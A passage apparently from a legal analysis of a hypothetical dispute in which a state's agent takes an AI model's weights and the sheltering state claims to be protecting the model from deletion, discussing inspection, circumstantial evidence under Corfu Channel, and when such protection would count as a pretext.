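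Refusing outside inspection is more ambiguous, because even a sincere government might fear that the inspectors were spies, though it could accept a neutral expert. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ allowed a state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the direct evidence was in territory that only the other state controlled. A government that rejected every form of inspection therefore could not expect to benefit from the resulting lack of proof.

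In the second version of the example case, suppose that the sheltering state passed its law three years before its agent took the weights. That timing helps the state, but a court would probably still find that the protection was a pretext if the defence ministry was using the model within weeks while local companies continued to delete their own old models. The finding would be even easier if the agent had also taken chip designs and plans for the next model.

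A court might accept the state's protection of the model as sincere, and its refusal to return the weights as lawful, if an independent guardian held the weights, no ministry could use them, local companies obeyed the same law and a neutral expert had confirmed all this. It would also help if the state had first asked the company not to delete the model. The state would still have to answer for sending an agent to take the weights.
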